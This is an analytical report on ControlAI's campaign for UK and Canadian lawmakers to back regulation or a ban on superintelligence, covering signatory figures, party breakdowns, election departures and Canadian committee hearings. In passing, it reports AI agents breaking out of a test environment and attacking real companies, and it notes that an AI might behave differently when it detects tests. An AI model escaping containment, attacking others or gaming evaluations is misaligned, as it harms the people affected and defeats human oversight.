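ControlAI announced in December 2025 that it had passed 100 supporters, and the Guardian reported it. According to TechRepublic's summary, *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (9 December 2025), the campaign wanted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to show independence from Washington and put enforceable limits on the most advanced AI. The US government opposed strict rules. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti called the British approach "timid" and thought mandatory safety standards could be needed within two years.

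Most of the "more than 100 parliamentarians" were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. If the mix was the same as in the following May, fewer than 40 of the first 100 were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons.

Several prominent signatories went further than the statement in their comments for the announcement. Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, compared developing superintelligence to the invention of nuclear weapons and called it potentially "the most perilous technological development" in history. He feared a race between countries and companies unless they coordinated their safeguards. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, warned that governments were far behind AI companies even though respected people in the industry were raising the alarm.

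Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, made the most detailed demands. He wanted explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, with off-switches, ways to retrain a system and independent oversight. These rules would not prohibit such systems. Officials gave the usual answer that AI was already regulated, and added that the government had to avoid hindering innovation.

### What the figures leave out

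By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories. According to lgonza, 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, including one with the prime minister's office. About three of its nine to fifteen staff worked full-time on British parliamentarians.

About 48.5% of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and were not already supporters signed afterwards. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) rounds this to one in two. The rate doesn't cover lawmakers who never agreed to meet. ControlAI says it wrote to all UK lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700 of them across the four parliaments and assemblies, and fewer than one in ten took a meeting. Those who gave up 45 minutes to hear about the risks of AI were likely more open to the argument than those who did not, so ControlAI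 would probably persuade far fewer than half of the other 1,500 if it could brief them.

The rate also excludes people who signed by email or had already decided before their meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings with undecided lawmakers, a rate of 48.5% would give only about 78 signatures, so more than 45 of the 125 signatories must fall into these excluded groups. They may have already read a good deal about AI or simply trusted a colleague, so a signature does not show that someone heard ControlAI's full case.

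Emails from constituents explain only a few of the signatures. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list are in the UK. They have sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two briefings. The emails may also have helped indirectly, since García Martínez says they made the issue more prominent for MPs.

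The share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose during the campaign. If one in three of the first 70 signed, about six in ten of the next 70 must have signed to bring the overall rate near half, unless some of the first group signed later. This fits her account of supporters bringing in their colleagues. Supporters may also have recommended people who were already sympathetic for the later meetings.

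Signatures slowed after the campaign reached 100. It probably had about 25 in mid-May 2025, judging by García Martínez's figures, and had passed 100 by early December, a gain of around 11 a month. The next 25 took five months. The most willing people may have already signed, or ControlAI may have been spending more time on legislation, since it had said that 2026 would be the year to turn support into policy. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of what parliamentarians were saying.

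### Comparison with other campaigns

To provide a benchmark for the figure of 125 names, lgonza and the co-author chose eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. For each, they estimated how many people signed up, how long it took and how many staff worked on Parliament. They also rated how much the campaign asked of its supporters, how new its issue was, and its advantages at launch, such as famous backers or founders with political connections.

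Both are members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded the group and belong to it. ControlAI also provided some of the data in private communication and could comment on a draft. The pair disclose all this as an "obvious potential conflict of interest" and invite criticism. Their calculations are worth checking because they conclude that giving more money to ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence.

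By their estimate, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, and only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched that rate. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU. The Big Ask, launched in 2005, was Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate change law. The campaign most like ControlAI's is probably that of Zero Hour, a small group that has asked parliamentarians since 2020 to back a Climate and Nature Bill.

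Two of the eight did not recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. The table gives the post's figures for the other six and yearly rates calculated from them.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Number | Period | Supporters a year | MPs a year | Staff on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
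| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125, about 45 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 34 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask | Signed a Commons motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
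| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of MPs | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | More than 375 | 40 years | 9 | Not given | 6–8 |

ControlAI's rate of 94 signatures a year includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. For MPs alone, ControlAI's rate is about 34 a year, almost the same as Zero Hour's and well under half that of the People's Pledge.

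Even 34 MPs a year may be too high, because the rate depends on when the campaign began. The post's 16-month count starts in December 2024, but García Martínez says she started asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September and began briefing them systematically in November. Counting from November gives 30 MPs a year, and counting from September gives 27.

Counting only MPs is unfair to ControlAI because it leaves out the time its staff spent on the Lords. With peers included, ControlAI gained about 70 Westminster signatories a year and Zero Hour 45. But Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years, while ControlAI's covers only the start of its campaign. The fairest test would compare the first 16 months of each, but the post has no figures for that.

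ControlAI's advantage in signatories per staff member is also doubtful. According to the post, it gained about 31 signatories a year for each person working on Parliament, more than Zero Hour. But Zero Hour had only one or two people doing that work, so its own rate was between 22 and 45, and these estimates are too rough to rank the two.

The post's ratings of how much each campaign asked for are also debatable. It rates both ControlAI and Zero Hour "high", although backing a particular bill, as Zero Hour asked, seems a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. The post's table rates signing the Big Ask's motion "moderate-high", but its text describes it as "low-commitment".

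ControlAI had some advantages at the start, although it claims to have had none. It lacked famous backers and insiders, and few people in Parliament had thought about superintelligence, but it could point to Labour's manifesto promise. The post also counts 61% support in a poll as an advantage for the People's Pledge, yet ControlAI's YouGov poll found that 79% of people wanted a UK regulator for AI. Voters may have cared more about the EU, though, and mildly held opinions don't put much pressure on MPs.

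The post wrongly says ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, slightly ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. For 125 signatories to be 8.9% of the total, the total must be about 1,400, which is roughly the 650 seats in the Commons plus the membership of the Lords. The figure therefore seems to include the 32 signatories from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not the 279 seats in their legislatures. Including those seats lowers the share to about 7.4%, and counting only Westminster signatories and seats lowers it to about 6.6%. Either way, the lead over the councillors' pledge more or less disappears.

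Even so, three people with no contacts persuaded about as many MPs a year as an established climate campaign, on a subject most of those MPs had barely considered. The other campaigns in the comparison were also all successful, so the standard is high. But the post's claim that the campaign's recruitment speed was "at or near the top" is true only if the count includes people whom most of the other campaigns were not trying to recruit.

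The post acknowledges that signatures are not laws. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, but ControlAI had won nothing comparable by May 2026. The post also acknowledges that some parliamentarians might have reached the same views without a briefing, given the amount of AI news. It still presents ControlAI as the main reason that British parliamentarians spoke out about extinction, which is plausible because the statement raised extinction with people who had mostly never considered it.

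### Ministers' meetings with the industry

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies were meeting ministers. Using official records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, outnumbering everyone else's by 8.7 to 1. Twelve AI companies also employed outside lobbying firms, including Meta and Amazon, which had three each.

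Comparing 530 meetings with one overstates the imbalance, because the two sides were trying to meet different people. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and had more than 160 meetings. MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody knows how often companies saw the same backbenchers, though several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them. The 530 meetings are also the total for more than 50 organisations, or about ten each, while ControlAI is a single non-profit. Some of those meetings were presumably about data centres or AI in hospitals rather than regulating the most powerful models. Ministers are also supposed to meet companies, as the post acknowledges.

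A better comparison is between single organisations at the same department. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there. ControlAI had none.

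## Spring 2026: who had signed in the UK, and who still held a seat

ControlAI had no meetings at the technology department, so its influence on the government depended largely on who had signed its statement. On 16 May 2026 its website listed 120 supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The list has 121 entries because Kim Johnson, a Labour MP, appears twice. On 5 May lgonza had reported 125, so five signatories, all MPs or peers, are missing from the site. They may have preferred not to be listed, or ControlAI may not have added them yet.

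### The count by party

The website does not list parties, so the table sorts the 120 people by the party or group they sat with that spring. For the elected chambers, it compares each party's count with the seats that party won in 2024 (Commons), 2021 (Scotland and Wales) and 2022 (Northern Ireland). Peers sometimes change groups, so the figures for the Lords could be out by one or two.

| Party or group | MPs | MSPs | MSs | MLAs | Peers |
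|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 of 411 | 1 of 22 | 5 of 30 | – | 9 |
| Conservative | 3 of 121 | 1 of 31 | 1 of 16 | – | 16 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 of 72 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | – | 3 |
| SNP | 5 of 9 | 9 of 64 | – | – | – |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 of 4 | – | 3 of 13 | – | 1 |
| Greens | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 | – | – | 0 |
| Alliance | 1 of 1 | – | – | 3 of 17 | – |
| SDLP | 1 of 2 | – | – | 3 of 8 | – |
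| People Before Profit | – | – | – | 1 of 1 | – |
| Reform UK | 0 of 5 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Crossbench | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| Bishops | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Others and non-affiliated | 0 of 21 | – | – | 0 of 64 | 3 |
| Total | 44 of 650 | 16 of 129 | 9 of 60 | 7 of 90 | 44 |

ControlAI calls its support "cross-party", and eight parties have at least one MP on its list, but support is strong only in the small ones. Every Plaid Cymru and Green MP elected in 2024 has signed, as have five of the nine from the Scottish National Party (SNP). These three parties won 17 of the 650 seats in the Commons and account for 13 of the 44 MPs on the list.

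More than half of the MPs who have signed are Labour, but they are only 6% of the MPs the party elected. Serving ministers cannot sign, but that explains little of the low rate. The law allows at most 95 ministers to sit and vote in the Commons, and excluding that many Labour MPs would raise the rate only to about 8%. One of the 72 Liberal Democrat MPs has signed, although Lord Clement-Jones, one of the campaign's most active supporters in the Lords, belongs to the party.

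No politician from Reform UK, Sinn Féin or the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) appears on the list. Sinn Féin and the DUP together won 52 of the 90 seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly. Baroness Foster used to lead the DUP but now sits in the Lords without a party.

Small parties may be easier to recruit because one persuaded MP can speak to all the others in an afternoon. Their MPs also risk less, since they don't expect jobs from the prime minister. The campaign's demand suits them too, because a small opposition party can ask the government to keep its promise without having to draft the law.

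### Conservative MPs and Conservative peers

Conservatives make up 7% of the MPs on the list and 36% of the peers. Part of this difference arises because the party has a smaller share of the Commons, where it won 19% of the seats in 2024, than of the Lords, where it had about a third in early 2026. Conservative peers have therefore signed roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the party's share of the MPs on the list is well under half its share of the Commons.

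In early 2026 the House of Lords had roughly 280 Conservative peers, 230 Labour peers and 180 crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Between 4 and 6% of each group had signed, with a slightly higher share among Conservatives than Labour peers.

Peers do not face voters, and most have no promotion to hope for. At least ten of the 16 Conservative peers on the list have already been ministers. A Conservative MP still has a career to protect in a party that has mostly argued for lighter regulation of business. ControlAI may also have met more Conservative peers than Conservative MPs, since peers often have more time.

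### How much weight the names carry

At least 20 of the signatories have been ministers in UK governments, about 15 of them peers. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* presented Lord Browne, a former defence minister, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, as leaders of the campaign. Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, was later responsible for data policy, and Viscount Camrose was minister for AI. Lord Butler of Brockwell was head of the civil service. Anneliese Dodds and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath were ministers under Starmer until 2025. These signatories can all get their warnings into newspapers, and some can presumably reach current ministers, but they have no more votes than other parliamentarians.

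A few signatories have more formal influence because they chair parliamentary committees, which can question ministers and require written replies to their reports. Bob Blackman, a Conservative MP, chairs both the 1922 Committee, which represents his party's backbenchers, and the Backbench Business Committee, which decides what MPs debate in the time set aside for them. The Backbench Business Committee has approved a Westminster Hall debate on the risks of advanced AI, according to lgonza. Lord Alton became chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, in 2024. Mondaq reported that this committee called for a new AI bill in September 2026. Committees decide collectively, so neither result can be credited to the chair alone. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises the technology department, is not among the signatories.

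Claire Hanna leads the SDLP, Naomi Long leads Alliance and Ross Greer is a co-leader of the Scottish Greens. Liz Saville Roberts and Ellie Chowns lead the Plaid Cymru and Green groups in the Commons. The leaders of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and Reform UK have not signed.

Since the 2024 election, Labour has suspended four of the 25 Labour MPs who signed, in each case for defying the leadership: John McDonnell in July 2024, then Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan a year later. That is about one in six, compared with roughly one in thirty of all Labour MPs. Whips give less weight to a signature from an MP who often rebels, because they expect it. But ten of the 25 entered the Commons only in 2024, and of those ten only Leishman and Duncan-Jordan have been suspended. The other eight probably had more to lose by signing than McDonnell did.

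### The departures of April and May 2026

Fourteen of the 120 people on the list online in mid-May had already left their legislatures. Some had retired, some had failed to win a seat, and others had lost their right to sit when the law changed.

That change was the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026, which removed the last members who sat in the Lords because they had inherited a title. Their right to sit ended with the parliamentary session on 29 April. Eight of the signatories were hereditary peers. Lords Bethell, Fairfax of Cameron, Inglewood and Strathcarron lost their seats, while Viscount Camrose, Earl Howe, Viscount Colville and Lord Ravensdale received life peerages on 12 May. According to the House of Lords Library, about a third of the 85 hereditary members received one, so the signatories did better than average. The government had agreed to the new peerages partly because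 the Conservatives said they relied on hereditary peers, especially on the front bench. Camrose and Howe, the campaign's two most senior hereditary supporters, were both Conservative frontbenchers.

Scotland voted on 7 May. Four of the 16 MSPs on the list did not stand again: Bill Kidd, Gordon MacDonald, Kevin Stewart and Elena Whitham, all from the SNP. The other 12 kept a seat. The Scottish Parliament's *MSPs not standing or not returned in the 2026 election* (2026) shows that 42 members stood down and 22 lost, about half the total, so the signatories kept seats at a higher rate than their colleagues.

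Wales voted on the same day, and only three of the nine signatories there won seats: Heledd Fychan and Peredur Owen Griffiths of Plaid Cymru, and Mike Hedges of Labour (Hayman and Jenkins 2026, *Senedd Election 2026*). Labour's fall from 30 seats to nine accounts for much of this, since five of the nine signatories were Labour. But Luke Fletcher of Plaid Cymru also failed to return, although his party more than tripled its seats.

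| Chamber | On the May list | Known to have left | Still sitting | Signatories' share of the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 0 | 44 | 7%, unchanged |
| House of Lords | 44 | 4 | 40 | About 5%, little changed |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 4 | 12 | 12%, then 9% |
| Senedd | 9 | 6 | 3 | 15%, then 3% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 0 | 7 | 8%, unchanged |
| Total | 120 | 14 | 106 | |

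The Senedd went from having the highest share of signatories of any chamber before the election to the lowest after it. It also grew from 60 members to 96, 66 of whom had never sat in it before, so ControlAI would have to start almost from the beginning there. Reform UK, which won no seats in either parliament in 2021, now has 34 in Wales and 17 in Scotland, according to Hayman and Jenkins and the Scottish Parliament. The campaign has no supporters in Reform, so this matters more to it than the loss of a few retiring MSPs.

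The 44 MPs and seven MLAs have not faced a general or Assembly election since signing, so it is not yet known how many would keep their seats. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns lgonza compared with ControlAI, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's MPs are spread across more parties, which gives it some protection, but 25 of them are Labour, and a bad election for Labour would remove many of them at once.

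ControlAI's public totals did not visibly fall after the departures. Fortune (2026) reported support from more than 125 lawmakers in late July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still said "over 125 UK lawmakers" in August. Removing the 14 who left from the 125 reported on 5 May leaves 111, so at least 15 more people would have had to sign by August for the claim to be true of sitting members. That is possible, since the campaign had gained about five a month over the winter, but a simpler explanation is that the total includes everyone who has ever signed. A ControlAI page from June said "over 100 UK lawmakers", which was true either way.

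### The change of prime minister

When Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, he had government posts to fill, and any signatory who accepted one would have had to defend the government's policy in public. It is unclear whether any signatory accepted a post, because ControlAI's list does not record who holds government office. A supporter who became a minister could stay on the list without making any further statement about AI.

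Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's justice minister, is the clearest case of a signatory in office. She already held the post when the campaign began, and she could sign because collective responsibility in London does not apply to ministers in the Northern Ireland Executive. In Wales, Plaid Cymru formed the government after the May election, according to the Senedd, so Fychan and Owen Griffiths moved from the opposition to the governing party. The campaign therefore has supporters in two devolved governing parties outside Labour, or three counting the SNP in Scotland. But Westminster largely sets the rules for AI companies, and none of these governments could pass the law the statement asks for.

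Some signatories became more active after July. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the campaign with ControlAI in July, Fortune reported. In September Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers in the Lords, according to TechRadar. That month Sobel also presented his bill, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham for a ban. At least the active supporters treated the statement as more than a demand on Starmer.

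No signatory is known to have withdrawn, although the website would show a withdrawal only as a missing name. Hunt has gone well beyond the text he signed. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that Britain should lead an international pause, which is much more demanding than binding regulation. He accepted that military powers have a reason to want superintelligence first, but thought they would endanger themselves by building it, because AI is increasingly part of their weapons and they could lose control of those systems. Camrose, who signed the same three paragraphs, wanted rules that would let development continue.

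### What the names cannot show

Readers cannot tell from a signature whether the signatory holds Hunt's view, Camrose's or hardly any view at all. The list also gives no dates. Someone who signed in early 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies in summer 2026, may be more worried now or may have forgotten signing.

The May list understates concern about superintelligence because it does not name some parliamentarians who have been active on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the Commons debate on AI safety, is not on it, and neither are Lord Strasburger and Baroness Neville-Jones, who spoke in the Lords debate on a moratorium. Any of the three could be among the five unnamed signatories. Darren Jones, a minister under Starmer, is not listed either, although in September he wrote to the prime minister and the OECD, urging the United Nations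 to intervene over what he called "the unsafe development of super intelligence", according to Mondaq.

The list also leaves out disagreement, because ControlAI publishes only the names of people who said yes. About half of the undecided parliamentarians it briefed did not sign, which by June could mean around 75 people who had heard the full case and declined or never replied. Some may think superintelligence is science fiction, and others may agree with every word but never sign campaign statements. A minister trying to predict a vote on AI regulation would learn more from these people than from the same number of new signatures.

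## 2025 and 2026: Canada, Germany and other national parliaments

ControlAI has asked Canadian legislators to support an international ban on superintelligence, while the statement British parliamentarians sign asks only for regulation. By June 2026, members of the three largest parties in Canada's House of Commons had supported the ban. Few politicians had gone on record about the danger before ControlAI began. According to lgonza, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI as of December 2024.

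### Briefings in Ottawa

Samuel Buteau, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada, has been an AI researcher for more than ten years and worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to lgonza, one ControlAI employee, presumably Buteau, had met about 100 lawmakers in some nine months by early May 2026. ControlAI claims to have reached more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. By that count, the campaign had reached more than a quarter of Canada's 343 MPs and 105 senators, compared with fewer than one in ten lawmakers in Britain.

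In Canada, Buteau alone was holding briefings about as fast as ControlAI's three staff in Britain, who held about 160 meetings in 16 months. Unlike García Martínez when she started, he could introduce himself as a former colleague of Canada's best-known AI scientist, and he could soon point to 100 British parliamentarians who had already signed a statement.

ControlAI says he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, more than the entire staff of any other non-profit in Canada briefed that month. All these figures come from the campaign or its allies, but outsiders could check the February claim because Canada requires lobbyists to report arranged meetings with MPs and senators in a public registry every month.

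### What the Canadian signatories ask for

The Canadian statement, unlike the British one, starts with a definition. The definition, which ControlAI reused from its British shutdown amendment, is based on the threat to national security and international stability. The signatories then say that many AI systems are harmless, but that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

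That overstates the 2023 warning a little. David Krueger, the computer scientist who initiated it, told a Commons committee that its signatories wanted AI treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (transcript at openparliament.ca). People can list two dangers as priorities without thinking them equally bad or likely.

Finally, the signatories want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Ronald Reagan used that phrase about nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union, which let each side inspect the other. The signatories do not say who would inspect AI developers or what the inspectors would look for.

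This is a much stronger demand than the British one, but in one respect it is easier to sign. British signatories call for a law that they might have to vote on, possibly against their own party. In Canada the cabinet negotiates and ratifies treaties, and Parliament votes only on any laws needed to carry them out. A Canadian MP could therefore sign and still consistently oppose every AI regulation proposed in Ottawa. Lord Markham's complaint about a one-sided moratorium does not apply either, since Canada would be asking other countries to stop too.

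Krueger, who has endorsed the Canadian statement, wants regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, but says developers "do not understand what they are building" and so could not comply with such rules. If he is right, an effective licensing law would work as a ban until the science improved, and the difference between regulation and prohibition would matter less. Regulators approve medicines based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work, so his argument depends on whether tests could replace understanding. Tests would be less reliable for an AI that behaved differently when it detected them.

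### Who signed

ControlAI listed 13 names on 3 June 2026. Three senators had joined by 19 June, bringing the list to 16, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The table compares the MPs with the seats each party won in 2025, though a few MPs have changed party since then.

| Party or Senate group | MPs | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 3 of 169: Guilbeault, Sgro, Wilkinson | – |
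| Conservative | 4 of 144: Godin, Stevenson, Viersen, Wagantall | 1: McCallum |
| Bloc Québécois | 1 of 22: Champoux, on behalf of all its MPs | – |
| New Democratic Party | 0 of 7 | – |
| Green | 0 of 1 | – |
| Independent MP | 1: Savard-Tremblay | – |
| Independent Senators Group | – | 2: Loffreda, Pate |
| Canadian Senators Group | – | 1: Deacon |
| Group not listed | – | 3: Quinn, Senior, White |
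| Total named | 9 | 7 |

Reported totals are much higher. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counts more than 30 MPs and senators at the launch. The Bloc Québécois almost certainly accounts for the difference. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, elected for the Bloc, had become an independent and signed individually. If the other 21 Bloc MPs count as supporters, the June total is 33 with the first 13 entries and 36 with the later senators.

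Well over half of the Canadian supporters therefore come from one signature. Martin Champoux's endorsement shows little about what his colleagues individually think, or whether they all read the text. But it is better evidence of how the party would vote than 21 separate signatures, because a party that has taken a position usually expects its MPs to follow it. No party in the British Parliament has signed as a body.

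With the Bloc included, 24 of the 29 MPs represent Quebec, where Bengio and Buteau have worked. Outside Quebec, the campaign has five MPs.

The few others are politically varied. Steven Guilbeault is a former Greenpeace activist, while Cathay Wagantall once introduced a bill to ban sex-selective abortion. Collective responsibility binds Canadian ministers too, but all three Liberals had left the cabinet by the time the list came out.

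Sixteen of the roughly 120 people briefed in Canada signed, a rate of 13%. Counting the whole Bloc raises the rate to 30%. ControlAI's rate in Britain was nearly 50%, but the Canadian list had been public for only a few weeks, and its demand was harder to accept than the British one.

### Committee hearings

Canadian parliamentary committees heard the case for a ban before ControlAI published its list. ControlAI says it testified to the House committees on ethics and on industry, and to the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications.

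The House ethics committee's hearings dealt most directly with superintelligence. They were part of a study of AI and its regulation that the committee agreed to on 17 September 2025. On 1 December it heard from Connor Leahy, who by April was ControlAI's US director, and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, Leahy based his case on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI capable of building better AIs starts a cycle that people may be unable to stop. He said that once such a system existed, "it might already be too late". A government that shares his view has to act before superintelligence exists, on incomplete evidence. He also told MPs that leading scientists thought superintelligence possible by 2030 or sooner. Some do, but others expect it to take decades or doubt that current methods can produce it.

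Leahy recommended that Canada recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international prohibition, and ban its development in Canada. The domestic ban, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), does not appear in the statement that MPs and senators later signed. Leaving it out probably made signing easier for Conservatives who dislike new regulation, but it also means that ControlAI cannot claim that its Canadian supporters back a domestic ban.

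On 2 February 2026 the same committee heard from Krueger and from Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Krueger said that he had looked for good reasons not to worry about extinction and found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said the subject had been taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. If so, experts' silence before 2023 was poor evidence that they thought AI was safe. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, answered the committee's questions three days later (*Evidence*, 2026).

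Bengio got most of the questions at the industry committee on 23 March, according to Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who testified beside him. Geist published his opening statement as *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026). He thought the pressure to "do something" quickly was understandable but risky, and he wanted Parliament to modernise privacy law and pass an AI transparency act first. He also warned against reviving an earlier bill modelled on the EU's approach. His examples were chatbots, copyright and data storage, and a government could take his advice on all of them while negotiating a treaty on superintelligence. But his warning about haste is hard to reconcile with Leahy's view that waiting for well-understood rules could mean waiting too long.

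Leahy testified to the Senate transport and communications committee on 15 April. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor on the same panel, wanted Canada to update its laws to deal with AI, according to the Senate of Canada. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) covered a Senate witness who demanded a ban to protect democracy as well as prevent extinction. Senators who find extinction far-fetched might still worry about a few companies gaining so much power.

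The Senate human rights committee has the clearest link to the signatures. Its chair, Paulette Senior, and Mary Jane McCallum were among the seven senators who attended when it began its AI study on 23 February (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026)), and both later signed ControlAI's statement. Senior's name appeared in June, after the committee had finished its hearings in May. The committee was mostly concerned with other issues. In the executive summary of the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, senators concentrate on jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination, and find the net effect on employment inconclusive.

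Andrea Miotti claims that ControlAI's work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in Ottawa. In the impact report, he also lists the witnesses, who included himself, Buteau and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. ControlAI probably had more influence on who testified than on whether the committees studied AI. If it had been working in Canada for nine months by early May 2026, it began around August 2025, about a month before the ethics committee agreed to its study. Most of the committees were also studying much broader questions. The industry committee took evidence on autonomous weapons and public trust, according to Giuliani (2026), a volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, and it finished on 16 June with a report due in the fall.

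Two days later, another Senate committee, on social affairs, tabled an interim report on AI, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), with a final report due by the end of December. Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* that, with so many studies under way, MPs from several parties were interested in a permanent House committee on AI. Their interest does not imply support for a ban, and the same is true of the MEPs who asked for such a committee in Brussels.

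### Canadian bills and government policy

Neither chamber is known to have considered a motion or bill to prohibit superintelligence. Canada also has no general AI law to which such a prohibition could be added. The previous attempt to pass one, Bill C-27, died when Justin Trudeau resigned as prime minister and prorogued Parliament, ending the session. In mid-2026 there were still "no binding legal obligations" specific to AI, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*.

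The Canadian government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce harmful content and intervene when users talk about suicide or violence. It would also create a digital safety regulator, which would take about 18 months to set up. These measures would not stop a company from training a more powerful model. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step if the government got the details right (Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

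Pressure on the government grew in September after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the person who carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). For most voters, the case for regulating AI was now about chatbots and violence. That could make MPs more willing to regulate AI companies without making them more likely to support a treaty on superintelligence.

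Solomon has avoided taking a position on the campaign's central claim. When he was asked at a Montreal conference in September whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously", and pointed to Canada's AI Safety Institute, which had received $50 million in the national strategy. He called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". He also announced that Canada and Germany would put up to $300 million into LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to design AI that is safe from the start. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported all this. The government was thus funding Bengio's alternative to the most dangerous systems without stopping companies from building those systems.

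Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued against the campaigners on the same panel. He said that people who put the chance of extinction at 10% were presenting a "gut vibe check" as a measurement, and accused Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, likewise argued that calls to slow down helped the leaders stay ahead. Gomez is right that such figures are personal judgements, but the Canadian statement does not contain one, and a government can take precautions without an exact probability. The second complaint is stronger against an agreement among the leading companies to slow down than against a ban on superintelligence, which would stop those companies first because they are the closest to building it.

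Carney has proposed a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Like the signatories' demand, his proposal would have Canada bring other governments together. But the Financial Stability Board cannot compel its members to act, and an AI board on that model could warn about superintelligence but could not forbid it.

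On 3 December 2026 Solomon said that setting up the board had become "more urgent". He was speaking days after an apparent attack on federal systems that officials described as AI-enabled and that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), he would not say whether the board would definitely be set up, and the new money he announced was $2 million for the safety institute's cybersecurity research.

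### Germany and the rest of the EU

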